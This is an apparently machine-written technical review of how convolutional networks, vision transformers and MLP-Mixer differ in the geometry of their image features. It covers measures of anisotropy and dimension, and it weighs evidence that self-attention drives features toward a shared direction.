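# How convolution, self-attention and token-mixing MLPs shape the geometry of image features

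## Convolution, self-attention and token-mixing MLPs, and how the shape of features is measured

An image-recognition network converts the pixels of a picture into lists of numbers, called features, and then converts these into an answer, such as the name of the object in the picture. Each list is a vector, a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, typically several hundred or a few thousand. Ten thousand pictures therefore give a cloud of at least ten thousand points at every layer of the network. The shape of this cloud can vary. It may fill the space evenly, or lie close to a few directions and leave the rest nearly empty.

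Three families of network build these clouds differently. Convolutional networks, the standard tool of computer vision from 2012 onwards, combine each small region of the image with its immediate neighbours. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which uses self-attention, a mechanism from language processing that can combine any region with any other. *MLP-Mixer* (Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues, 2021) replaced attention with a simpler operation, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) applied across the regions of the image. The MLP here consists of two weight matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them.

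All three reach similar accuracy. Among models pre-trained on JFT-300M, Google's in-house set of 300 million images, Tolstikhin and colleagues list scores between 87.5 and 89.2 per cent on ImageNet, the standard benchmark with a thousand categories. Convolutional networks have both the lowest and highest scores, with the transformer and the Mixer in between. Similar scores do not imply similar features, and it is not obvious what shape a cloud of features should have. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (Rudman and Eickhoff, 2023) fine-tuned three language models to spread their features less evenly, and performance improved on most of their tasks. Much other work on language models had treated evenness as desirable.

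### An image as a grid of vectors

A vision transformer first cuts the image into square patches. With patches of 16 × 16 pixels, an image of 224 × 224 pixels gives a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, and a single learned matrix, shared by all patches, maps them to a vector of $C$ entries. The network keeps these vectors in a table with $N = 196$ rows and $C$ columns. Each row is a position, or token, which means one grid location and its vector. Each column is a channel, which means one entry of the vector across the whole grid. MLP-Mixer starts in the same way. Most convolutional networks start from a finer grid and coarsen it in stages while adding channels. ResNet-50, a common reference model, ends on a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 channels.

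The layers that follow perform two operations. Token mixing passes information between positions, and channel mixing recombines the entries of each position's vector separately. Convolutions often do both at once, which is one reason the three families are hard to compare.

### The three mixing layers

Write $x_i$ for the vector at position $i$ before the layer and $y_i$ for the vector after it. A 3 by 3 convolution computes

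$$y_i = \sum_{\delta \in \Delta} W_\delta \, x_{i+\delta},$$

where $\Delta$ holds the nine steps to the position itself and its eight neighbours, and each $W_\delta$ is a $C \times C$ matrix. The nine matrices together form the kernel. Every position uses the same kernel, so shifting the image shifts the output by the same amount, a property known as translation equivariance. With 768 channels the kernel has about 5.3 million weights. A cheaper version, the depthwise convolution, keeps each channel separate: the matrices become diagonal, and the count falls to 6,912.

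Self-attention computes its mixing weights afresh for each image. Three learned matrices turn each vector into a query $q_i = U_q x_i$, a key $k_i = U_k x_i$ and a value $v_i = U_v x_i$, each with $D_h$ entries. Then

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{D_h}\right)}{\sum_{m=1}^{N} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{D_h}\right)}, \qquad y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{N} A_{ij}\, v_j .$$

The weight $A_{ij}$ is large when the query at position $i$ points the same way as the key at position $j$. The weights in each row are positive and add up to 1, so the output at a position is a weighted average of the values at every position. In practice, models run several of these computations, called heads, in parallel and combine the results with one more matrix. ViT-Base, the smallest standard vision transformer in the original paper, has 12 heads of 64 entries each. The formula doesn't depend on where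 a patch lies in the image, so the network adds a learned position embedding, one vector for each location, to the patch vectors before the first layer.

A token-mixing MLP acts on columns of the table. For channel $c$, with $X_{*,c}$ the list of that channel's values at all $N$ positions,

$$Y_{*,c} = W_2 \, \sigma\left(W_1 X_{*,c}\right).$$

$W_1$ maps the $N$ values to $D_S$ intermediate ones, $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function applied to each number separately, and $W_2$ maps the result back to $N$ values. All images and channels share the two matrices, which are fixed after training. In Tolstikhin and colleagues' B/16 model the sizes are 196, 384 and 196, which makes about 150,000 weights, roughly 3 per cent of the weights in the layer. The rest do channel mixing. Because $W_1$ has one column per position, it can treat each position differently, so the Mixer needs no position embeddings.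 For the same reason, the matrices fit only one grid size, and a higher-resolution image requires larger ones.

Leaving aside the nonlinearity and everything that happens to channels, all three layers have the form $y_i = \sum_j M_{ij} x_j$ with a 196 by 196 table of weights $M$. For a convolution, $M_{ij}$ is zero unless $i$ and $j$ are neighbours, and otherwise depends only on the step from one to the other. For attention, $M$ changes with each image. For the Mixer, $M$ is fixed, and training may put anything in it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Are we ready for a new paradigm shift?*, a survey of MLP-based vision networks, describe the token-mixing MLP accordingly as an enlarged depthwise convolution whose channels share their weights. Their comparison comes down to this:

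| Mixing layer | Mixing weights | Reach of one layer | Same weights at every position | Same weights for every channel | Order of weight count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | fixed after training | $k \times k$ window | yes | no | $k^2C^2$ |
| Depthwise convolution | fixed after training | $k \times k$ window | yes | no | $k^2C$ |
| Self-attention | computed from the image | all positions | yes | no | $3C^2$ |
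| Token-mixing MLP | fixed after training | all positions | no | yes | $N^2$ |

Going from convolution to attention changes at least the layer's reach and the origin of its weights. These can change separately. HaloNet, one of the models in Tolstikhin and colleagues' comparison, keeps the layout of a ResNet but uses self-attention within local windows. A difference between a ResNet and a vision transformer is therefore not by itself evidence about global mixing.

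The table also describes the families' inductive bias, meaning what an architecture, before any training, makes easier or harder to learn. Dosovitskiy and colleagues note that a convolutional network has locality, two-dimensional neighbourhoods and translation equivariance built into each layer. In a vision transformer, only the channel-mixing MLPs are local and translation-equivariant. Its position embeddings carry no information about the grid at the start of training, so the network has to learn all spatial relations from examples.

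### The parts around the mixing layer

A mixing layer never works alone. In a vision transformer and in a Mixer, one block consists of

$$X' = X + \mathrm{Mix}(\mathrm{LN}(X)), \qquad X'' = X' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(X')),$$

where $\mathrm{Mix}$ is either self-attention or the token-mixing MLP, and the second MLP does the channel mixing: two matrices with a nonlinearity between them, acting on each row of the table separately. Convolutional networks do the same job with 1 by 1 convolutions. The terms $X$ and $X'$ outside the functions are skip connections, paths that add a layer's input to its output. They matter for geometry because the features at any depth are then a sum of everything earlier layers produced. A mixing layer can only add to that sum, however drastic its own output may be.

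At each position, layer normalisation ($\mathrm{LN}$) subtracts the mean of the feature vector's channels, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Batch normalisation, the usual choice in ResNets, instead subtracts each channel's mean over many images. It therefore removes any vector $\mu$ that is added to all feature vectors, though its learned shift can add a constant vector back. Layer normalisation generally leaves most of $\mu$ in place, because it subtracts the same number from all $C$ channels, while $\mu$ can have a different value in each.

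Vision Transformer and Mixer share this skeleton almost exactly, so comparing them is the better way to isolate the effect of the mixing layer. A standard ResNet differs from both in its grid, its normalisation and the placement of its nonlinearities, as well as in its mixing layer. ResNets also differ from one another. For their baseline ResNets, for example, Dosovitskiy and colleagues replaced batch normalisation with group normalisation, which computes its averages within a single image, because the change improves transfer to new tasks.

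### How far information travels in one layer

The receptive field of a feature is the part of the image that can influence it. For a stack of $L$ convolutions with kernel sizes $k_l$ and strides $s_l$ (the stride is the number of steps the kernel moves between outputs), Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the width

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1) \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i .$$

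With 3 by 3 kernels and stride 1 throughout, each layer widens the receptive field by two positions, so its width after $L$ layers is $1 + 2L$. Three layers give a width of 7.

On the 14 by 14 grid, opposite corners are 13 steps apart in each direction. A 3 by 3 convolution carries information one step per layer, so one corner can influence the other only after 13 layers. A central position can receive information from every patch after seven layers, when its receptive field is 15 patches wide. Self-attention and the token-mixing MLP connect all 196 positions in one layer.

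Strides let information cross the image in fewer layers, because each step on a coarser grid covers more pixels. Araujo and colleagues compute a receptive field of 483 pixels at the end of ResNet-50, more than twice the width of a 224-pixel image, but only 212 pixels for the older VGG-16. By its last layers, a modern convolutional network can in principle combine information from the whole image. The architecture families differ in how early they can do this.

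A receptive field marks only which input pixels could influence an output. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied how much each pixel changes the output. A pixel near the centre of the field has many more paths through the layers to the output than a pixel at the edge. In the case of the two corners, a path takes one of nine steps at each of 13 layers, so $9^{13}$ paths, about 2.5 trillion, end at a given position, ignoring the border of the grid. Exactly one of them comes from the opposite corner.

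Luo and colleagues proved for simplified networks that the influence takes the shape of a bell curve. With uniform kernels, its standard deviation after $n$ layers is $\sqrt{n(k^2-1)/12}$. For 13 layers of 3 by 3 kernels, this is 2.9 positions, while the theoretical reach is 13 positions on each side. The effective field grows with the square root of depth, while the theoretical one grows in proportion to depth. In their simulations, the growth exponents were close to the predicted half. They also found that skip connections shrink the effective field, that strides enlarge it, and that random initial weights can leave it small until training widens it. Attention and the Mixer directly connect every two positions from the first layer, though a trained network may learn to use mostly the connections between nearby positions.

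### One vector per image, or many

A classifier needs one vector for the whole image, but the grid has 196. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) describes the two standard ways to produce it. Global average pooling takes the mean $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i x_i$ over positions. A class token is an extra learned vector that joins the grid as a 197th row before the first layer, gathers information from the patches through attention, and represents the image at the end. The original vision transformer uses a class token, while MLP-Mixer averages. Some later transformers, including Swin and CPVT, also average, according to the related-work survey in *Maximizing the Position Embedding for Vision Transformers with Global Average Pooling* (2025). The survey notes that averaging ignores translation by construction, while a class token has to learn to do so.

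The choice of pooling hardly affects accuracy. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) found that the class token, averaging and learned attention-based pooling all performed similarly. The choice of vectors can affect geometry a good deal, though, because it determines which points make up the cloud. A study may use one pooled vector per image, the class token, or every position as a separate point. *InTrain* (2026), a method for ranking untrained architectures, treats every position in a convolutional layer as a point, so $n$ images on an $H$ by $W$ grid yield $nHW$ points in $C$ dimensions. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) instead flattens each convolutional map into one long vector before comparing images. For the final map of ResNet-50, that vector would have 7 × 7 × 2,048 = 100,352 entries.

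A component that is the same in every image but varies across positions, such as a position embedding, is part of the mean when each feature map is flattened into one vector, but part of the spread when each position is treated as a separate vector. The positions within an image can also be close together while different images remain far apart, or the reverse. Anyone claiming that features are similar therefore needs to specify which vectors are being compared.

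### Measuring the shape of a cloud

Let $\mu$ be the average of the vectors in the cloud and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, which records how they vary around $\mu$. The eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$ of $\Sigma$ are the variances along the cloud's principal axes, or principal components, and together they form its spectrum. *IsoScore* (Rudman, Gillman and colleagues, 2021) gives the strict definition of isotropy, which is that the covariance is proportional to the identity matrix, or equivalently that all the eigenvalues are equal. Anisotropy is any departure from isotropy.

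Much of the literature uses "anisotropy" more loosely, for any crowding of features into some directions. Features may crowd because they vary along only a few axes, which shows in the spectrum. They may also crowd because they share a large average $\mu$ that pushes them all the same way. Researchers call this drift, and it does not show in the covariance. "Isotropic" means something else when applied to a network's design. Tolstikhin and colleagues call the Mixer isotropic because all its layers have the same input size, whereas most convolutional networks are pyramid-shaped. An architecture that is isotropic in this sense may still produce highly anisotropic features.

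**Mean cosine similarity** is the most common measure, and it responds to drift. It draws pairs of vectors at random and averages the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\overline{\cos} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|} \sum_{(i,j) \in \mathcal{P}} \frac{x_i \cdot x_j}{\lVert x_i \rVert \, \lVert x_j \rVert},$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of sampled pairs. A value near 0 means that the vectors point in unrelated directions, and a value near 1 that they all point the same way. For independent draws the expected value equals the squared length of the average unit vector, so the measure detects a common direction and nothing else.

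In a cloud of points in 768 dimensions, centred on the origin with variance 1 in every direction, points typically lie about $\sqrt{768} \approx 28$ from the centre, and the mean cosine between them is 0. Adding the same vector $\mu$, also of length 28, to every point raises the mean cosine to about 0.5. Two shifted points $\mu + a$ and $\mu + b$ have an inner product of about $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$, because $a$ and $b$ are nearly at right angles to each other and to $\mu$, and each shifted point has a squared length of about $2\lVert\mu\rVert^2$. The covariance does not change, because it measures deviations from the mean, so the cloud is still perfectly isotropic by the strict definition.

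The mean cosine can just as easily rate an anisotropic cloud as isotropic. Rudman and colleagues generated centred two-dimensional clouds whose variance along one axis was 1, 3 or 75 times that along the other, and the mean cosine rated all three as perfectly isotropic. They conclude that it does not measure isotropy, which is right under their definition. It is still useful for detecting drift, as long as it is used only for that.

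The mean cosine also depends on whether the vectors come from single positions or are pooled over an image. With drift of length $\lVert\mu\rVert$ and typical deviation $s$, it is roughly $\lVert\mu\rVert^2 / (\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + s^2)$. Suppose that $\lVert\mu\rVert^2 = 1$ and that single positions have $s^2 = 1$, of which 0.1 is shared by all positions in an image and 0.9 varies independently between them. Vectors from single positions in different images then have a mean cosine of 0.5. Averaging over 196 positions reduces the 0.9 to about 0.005, so the pooled vectors of the same layer have a mean cosine of about 0.9. Neighbouring patches in real images are not independent, so pooling raises the mean cosine by less than this.

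**Participation ratio and effective rank** measure the spectrum. Both are smooth counts of the directions that carry the variance:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}, \qquad \mathrm{ER} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right), \quad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}.$$

The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the variance shares, so it is largest when all the shares are equal. If $K$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank and the participation ratio both equal $K$. Otherwise the participation ratio is smaller, as *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) shows.

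A three-dimensional cloud with variances 8, 1 and 1 has a participation ratio of $10^2 / (64 + 1 + 1)$, or about 1.5. The shares of variance are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and their entropy is 0.64, so the effective rank is about 1.9. An even cloud would score 3 on both measures. Adding ten more directions with a variance of 0.1 each raises the participation ratio from 1.5 to 1.8 and the effective rank from 1.9 to 3.0. The effective rank responds more strongly to a long tail of small variances, as *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), a study of variety in the output of language models, also notes.

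Two conventions can change these numbers even when the features stay the same. The first is whether the entropy formula uses the variances or the singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the variances. *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022) gives the version with singular values as the standard form and mentions their squares as an alternative. For variances of 8, 1 and 1, the formula gives 2.6 with singular values and 1.9 with variances. The second convention is centring, which means subtracting the average first. Without it, the spectrum includes the drift as if it were a direction of variation. In the 768-dimensional cloud above, whose drift is as long as its typical deviation, the participation ratio is 768 with centring and about 4 without. Some studies centre routinely, including *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025), which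 also divides the effective rank by the width of the layer so that layers of different widths can be compared.

Rudman and colleagues proposed IsoScore as a replacement for these tools. It rescales the list of variances to a standard length, measures its distance from a list of ones, and converts that distance into a score between 0 (all variance on one axis) and 1 (perfect isotropy). Substituting their definitions into one another gives a simpler result than the seven-step recipe suggests:

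$$\mathrm{IsoScore} = \frac{\mathrm{PR} - 1}{d - 1}.$$

IsoScore is the participation ratio rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In the IsoScore paper's example, three of nine dimensions have equal variance and the rest have none, which gives a score of $(3-1)/(9-1) = 0.25$.

Too few images distort all of these. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, found that, on average and under mild assumptions, the measured participation ratio obeys

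$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{measured}}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{true}}},$$

with $P$ the number of inputs and $Q$ the number of recorded neurons. The middle term corrects for neurons that nobody recorded, as in brain experiments, and drops out when one has the whole layer. A layer with a true value of 100 would then come out at about 83 from 500 images and at about 33 from 50. Chun and colleagues supply a corrected estimator. Studies without such a correction tend to understate dimension, and they understate it most for the layers that spread widest.

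**Feature rank**, a cruder measure, is the number of principal components needed to hold 99 per cent of the variance. For variances of 8, 1 and 1 it is 3. Adding the ten small directions raises it to 12 out of 13, although the participation ratio of the same cloud is 1.8. The two differ because feature rank counts nearly every direction present, while the participation ratio mainly reflects the dominant ones. Any such threshold is also arbitrary. Rudman and colleagues object to a related measure, the share of variance in a preset number of components, arguing that it makes spaces of different width hard to compare.

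**Intrinsic dimension** is the number of coordinates needed to describe the surface on which the features lie, without assuming that the surface is flat. *Intrinsic Dimension Correlation* (2024) gives the example of the world's cities, which sit in three-dimensional space but can be located by latitude and longitude alone, because they lie on a sphere. Intrinsic dimension can be much lower than the spectral measures. For example, the closed curve $(\cos t, \sin t, \cos 2t, \sin 2t, \dots, \cos 50t, \sin 50t)$ has equal variance in 100 directions, so its participation ratio is 100, but its intrinsic dimension is 1 because it is a curve.

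The usual estimator is TwoNN, which needs only the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023) explains that if points have constant density in each small region, the ratio $r_2/r_1$ follows a Pareto distribution whose shape parameter is the dimension $D$, so the probability that the ratio exceeds $m$ is $m^{-D}$. The median ratio is 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.035 in twenty. Estimates of high dimensions therefore depend on very small differences in distance, which is one reason to treat them with care. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) applies the method layer by layer to AlexNet, VGG and ResNet models, using sets of 500 images from the largest ImageNet categories.

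**Centred kernel alignment (CKA)** answers a different sort of question. The other measures describe one cloud, and CKA compares two. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, pass the same images through two layers, which may belong to different networks and have different widths, and put the centred features in tables $X$ and $Y$ with one row per image. The linear version is

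$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score equals the cosine between two tables of similarities, each listing how alike every pair of images is according to one of the layers. It runs from 0 to 1. Rotating a cloud or enlarging it uniformly leaves the score as it was, and so does drift, which the centring removes.

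Stretching a cloud unevenly lowers its CKA with the original. An even cloud in three dimensions and the same cloud stretched until its variances are 8, 1 and 1 have a CKA of 0.71, although a simple linear map turns one into the other. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this sensitivity. They proved that an index which ignores every invertible linear map gives the same score to all representations with at least as many dimensions as there are images, provided their rank equals the number of images, so it cannot distinguish between such wide layers. A high CKA means that two layers arrange the images similarly, but it does not show whether the images are spread out or crowded together.

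Researchers have proposed five explanations for the shapes they find with these tools. The first is that self-attention itself drives features towards a shared direction. The second is that global mixing makes the features at different positions in an image alike faster than local mixing does. The third is that the locality built into convolution gives features their structure. The fourth is that depth compresses the features of every architecture, and the fifth is that the data and the training procedure set the dimension whatever the architecture. Three questions help to distinguish these explanations. Do the families still differ when researchers measure them all with one protocol? If they do, does the mixing layer cause the difference, or do the skip connections, normalisation and pooling around it? And how much of a pre-trained network's geometry survives fine-tuning, its further training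 on a new task?

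## The view that self-attention drives features towards a shared direction

Researchers first noticed the crowding of features in language models. In BERT and GPT-2, both transformers, the hidden vectors of two unrelated words tend to be at a small angle to each other. The usual explanation was that most words are rare, and the training loss keeps pushing the vectors of rare and unused words in the same direction until all the vectors shift. Godey and colleagues doubted that this fully explained the effect. They measured four language models that read characters or bytes, which should largely avoid the problem of rare words. All four had a raised mean cosine similarity in at least one layer, and the models that also predict characters or bytes seemed to have the highest values. In speech transformers, the mean was at least 0.2 in every layer of every model. For comparison, only one in twenty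 pairs of independent random vectors in 768 dimensions has a cosine above 0.06. Godey and colleagues concluded that the transformer itself is at least partly the cause, and they identified self-attention as the source.

### The comparison on ImageNet

To compare transformers with other kinds of networks, they passed ImageNet validation images through four vision transformers (ViT, BEiT, MiT and DeiT) and five networks that they grouped as convolution-based (ResNet, EfficientNet, CvT, ConvNeXt and VAN), and computed the mean cosine at every layer. BEiT and DeiT were clearly anisotropic in some layers, while MiT was isotropic and ViT had a low mean cosine at every layer. Among the convolution-based networks, only ResNet-50 was anisotropic, and it became less so with depth.

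The groups do differ, but less than the paper's title implies by calling anisotropy inherent to self-attention. Two of the four transformers hardly showed it. DeiT is nearly the same network as ViT but has a different training recipe, so self-attention cannot explain why one has a high mean cosine and the other a low one. The grouping is also blurred, because CvT, grouped with the convolutional networks, is a transformer with convolutions in its attention layers, and MiT, grouped with the transformers, has small convolutions in its channel-mixing MLPs. Both were isotropic. Convolution may keep their features spread out, but two hybrids with many other differences are weak evidence for that.

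The two groups also supplied different kinds of vector, flattened maps for the convolutional networks and single tokens for the transformers. This doesn't affect the mean cosine if every position has the same drift and a similar length, but it has a large effect when a few positions have much longer vectors than the rest. For example, a 7 by 7 map might have five positions that cover an object, with vectors of length 10 pointing in unrelated directions, and 44 background positions, with vectors of length 1 that point the same way in every image. Pairs of single positions then have a mean cosine of about 0.8, because most pairs consist of two background vectors. The flattened maps have a mean cosine of about 0.07, because the object vectors account for nearly all of each map's length.

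Yu and Park (2026), in *Norm or Direction?*, found long vectors on objects in the last block of MambaOut, a network that mixes positions with 7 by 7 depthwise convolutions. Flattening may therefore have hidden a shared direction in some of the networks that Godey and colleagues rated as isotropic.

*Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports the opposite ranking, using one vector per image. Across the final features of 5,000 images, the mean cosine was 0.56 for a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet labels and 0.47 for the vision transformer in CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions. The ResNet result shows that a trained network without attention can have a strong shared direction. The comparison does not show that convolution crowds features more than attention does, because the two networks were trained differently and the ResNet's features are averages over positions,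 which tends to raise the cosine.

Features can also share a direction in an untrained network. When pairs of images were passed through a ResNet with random weights, their features had a mean cosine similarity of 0.99. Liang and colleagues traced the effect to nonlinear functions. Random MLPs without a nonlinearity hardly raised the cosine, while a two-layer MLP with a sigmoid, which maps every number into the range from 0 to 1, raised it to 0.99.

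This may explain ResNet-50's odd place in the ImageNet comparison. Every block of a standard ResNet ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so its features have no negative entries. Passing independent normally distributed numbers through a ReLU gives vectors with a mean cosine of $1/\pi$, or about 0.32, even without attention or training. EfficientNet and ConvNeXt blocks don't end with a ReLU. Godey and colleagues suggested instead that batch normalisation reduces the drift in some of these networks, though they noted that ConvNeXt is isotropic without it.

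### Does drift account for the cosines?

Godey and colleagues tested whether drift explains the anisotropy they found. For each model, they checked whether the length of the mean feature vector and the mean cosine tend to rise together across layers. The two generally rose together in vision transformers, but not in most convolutional networks. The workshop version of the paper, *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2023), reports the opposite, that drift accounts for the anisotropy of some convolutional networks but not for that of vision transformers.

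Neither version can settle the matter with this test. Vectors with a high mean cosine always share a direction, but the raw length of their mean is little evidence of this unless one also knows how far the features spread around it, and that spread can change from layer to layer. Godey and colleagues acknowledge that the test may not suit such noisy data. The lack of a correlation in convolutional networks is therefore weak evidence that their features crowd together for some other reason.

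### From a shared bias to sharp attention

The proposed mechanism starts with a vector $\mu$ shared by all inputs to an attention layer. It gives the queries a shared component $\bar q = U_q \mu$ and the keys a shared component $\bar k = U_k \mu$. As $\mu$ grows, the products of queries and keys move away from zero. The softmax turns larger differences between scores into more uneven weights. With scores of 1, 0 and 0 the largest weight is 0.58, and with scores of 3, 0 and 0 it is 0.91. Attention becomes sharp, meaning that each position draws on only a few others. If sharp attention helps the model do its task, training will favour parameters that produce the drift towards a shared direction.

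The step from large scores to sharp weights needs care, because adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax unchanged. Write each query as $q_i = \bar q + \tilde q_i$ and each key as $k_j = \bar k + \tilde k_j$, where the tilde marks the part that varies between positions. Then

$$q_i \cdot k_j = q_i \cdot \bar k + \bar q \cdot \tilde k_j + \tilde q_i \cdot \tilde k_j .$$

The term $q_i \cdot \bar k$ is the same for every $j$, so it cancels, and the shared part of the keys has no direct effect on the attention weights, however large it is. The shared part of the queries does affect them, through $\bar q \cdot \tilde k_j$, which ranks the positions in the same order for every query. Drift can therefore sharpen attention, but it does so by making every position attend to the same few targets.

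Godey and colleagues tested the effect on a single untrained block with BERT's initial weights. They drew 16 sequences of 512 random embeddings, added the same random vector to every embedding, and varied its length. As the vector grew, the queries and keys grew longer, the attention scores moved away from zero, and the softmax gave higher maximum and lower minimum weights. The output had a slightly higher mean cosine than the input at every length, including zero. At one length of the added vector, the embeddings left the block as long as they entered it, and this length was of the same order as that of the hidden vectors in trained BERT. The sharpening was small when the added vector was short, and they say the experiment only hints at a benefit for attention.

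Two features of this experiment limit what it shows about images. First, Godey and colleagues compared the input and output of the whole block, which includes a nonlinear channel-mixing MLP, and Liang and colleagues' results suggest that such an MLP can raise the cosine on its own. Second, BERT applies layer normalisation after attention, so the added vector lengthens the queries while the differences between keys stay the same. A standard vision transformer normalises before attention, which fixes the total length of each input, so a larger shared component makes the differences between keys smaller. With random weights, the scores would then vary less between positions and attention would become flatter. A trained vision transformer could still learn weights that exploit a shared direction, but the untrained experiment gives no reason to expect it.

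### What happens during training

Godey and colleagues also studied how this alignment develops during training, using MultiBERT, a set of BERT models with checkpoints from many stages of training. They passed 128 text samples through the checkpoints and tracked the mean query and mean key of each attention head. The two means started out unrelated and then lined up, in the same direction in the early layers and in opposite directions in the late ones. In the two heads plotted as typical, alignment in the same direction began within a few steps, and alignment in opposite directions began after 8 per cent of training. Over the same period, the product of the two means grew in size, and the attention weights became sharper in every layer. Runs from other random starting points gave similar results.

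The product of the means cancels in the softmax, so its growth cannot by itself explain the sharpening. The alignment could still contribute if positions differ in how far their keys lie along the shared direction, because a long query in that direction would then give those positions very different scores. It is also unclear whether the drift causes the sharpening or the reverse. Godey and colleagues raise the possibility that training favours sharp attention for other reasons and produces drift as a side effect. They state that their results are correlations and do not prove that sharp attention requires anisotropic queries and keys.

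The training evidence comes entirely from language, because the researchers knew of no image models with published checkpoints. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, offer another explanation for anisotropy in language models. They attribute it to the uneven frequency of words and to training that amplifies a few directions. In the decoder models they studied, the embeddings of frequent words moved less during training than those of rare words, with a correlation of about −0.5 between frequency and movement. Image patches have no word frequency, so this part of their account does not carry over to vision transformers. Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, found that the large models of the Pythia family have isotropic embedding spaces, so self-attention alone is evidently not enough to produce a shared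 direction.

### Attention layers inside a hybrid model

The most direct test so far of whether attention layers change the geometry also comes from language models. In *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) compared transformers with state-space models, which read a text in order and carry forward a fixed-size summary. They paired Pythia with Mamba at 1.4 billion parameters and Falcon with FalconMamba at 7 billion, and collected about 500,000 token vectors from each layer. In all but the final layers, the state-space models had the higher effective rank (RankMe, computed from singular values). They also had much higher IsoScores and a smaller share of variance in the first principal component.

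They also measured Jamba2, which alternates attention layers with Mamba layers, because pairs of separate models differ in many ways. The effective rank dropped and the share of the first principal component rose after each attention layer, and both moved back over the Mamba layers that followed. Differences in data or training recipe cannot explain this alternation, since the layers belong to one trained network and act on the same features.

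Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also write that IsoScore rises after the attention layers. That would mean more isotropy, but they interpret the result as a shift towards the transformers' less isotropic geometry. IsoScore is a rescaled participation ratio, and a participation ratio cannot exceed $1/p_1^2$, where $p_1$ is the share of the first component. A rise in that share from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the limit from 4 to 2.8. A wording error seems the most likely explanation, and the effective rank and the first component's share are safer measures.

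They read the result as support for Godey and colleagues, but Godey and colleagues used the mean cosine, which detects drift in a shared direction, while the first principal component's share of the variance does not. The hybrid model shows that attention layers concentrate variance along one axis, but not that these layers push all vectors the same way. The axis also seems to matter little for what the models can represent. When Ben-Artzy and Schwartz compressed each layer's vectors through a narrow bottleneck, predictions suffered about equally in both families, apart from the last state-space layer. Removing the top principal components also hurt the recovery of facts about equally in both.

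### A few very long vectors

Vision transformers have another source of dominant directions. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) found that some patches in DINOv2, a vision transformer that Meta trained without labels, have output vectors about ten times as long as the others. In the largest version, 2.4 per cent of patches passed the paper's threshold. These high-norm tokens separated from the rest around layer 15 of 40, appeared only after a third of training, and occurred only in the three largest of six model sizes. They sat mostly on plain background, on patches that closely resembled their neighbours. A simple classifier could identify the position of a normal token 41.7 per cent of the time, but that of a high-norm token only 22.8 per cent of the time. In recognising the aircraft model in a picture, a single high-norm token gave 79.1 per cent accuracy,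 compared with 17.1 per cent for a single normal one. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. Adding a few extra learned tokens, called registers, to the input removed the long vectors from the patches.

Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2024), in *SINDER*, measured the directions of these tokens in the same model. High-norm tokens within one image are 3.1 degrees apart on average, against 72.8 degrees for all patches, and their average directions in different images differ by only 5.5 degrees. Wang and colleagues took this to mean that the tokens hold almost no information about the image, contrary to Darcet and colleagues. But the small angles don't rule out such information, because the tokens are so long. Their average length is 434, so two of them 5.5 degrees apart differ by a vector of length 42, while a normal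 token has an average length of 58.

High-norm tokens affect some measures of geometry much more than others. If 2.4 per cent of tokens have length 434 along one direction and the others have length 58 in scattered directions, the shared direction holds about 57 per cent of the variance. The participation ratio is then at most about 3, in a space of 1,536 dimensions. The mean cosine hardly changes, because only one random pair in about 1,800 consists of two high-norm tokens. A mean cosine near zero, which Godey and colleagues found for some vision transformers, therefore does not rule out one direction dominating the spectrum. The measurements also depend on the layer, because the final layer normalisation gives all tokens a similar length, which cuts the high-norm tokens' share of the variance to a few per cent.

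Attention does not seem to create these vectors. Wang and colleagues simplified each layer to a matrix by considering an input of a single token, for which attention has nothing to mix. They multiplied the matrices and found the direction that the product stretches most. After layer 20, this direction, computed from the weights alone, was very close to that of the real high-norm tokens.

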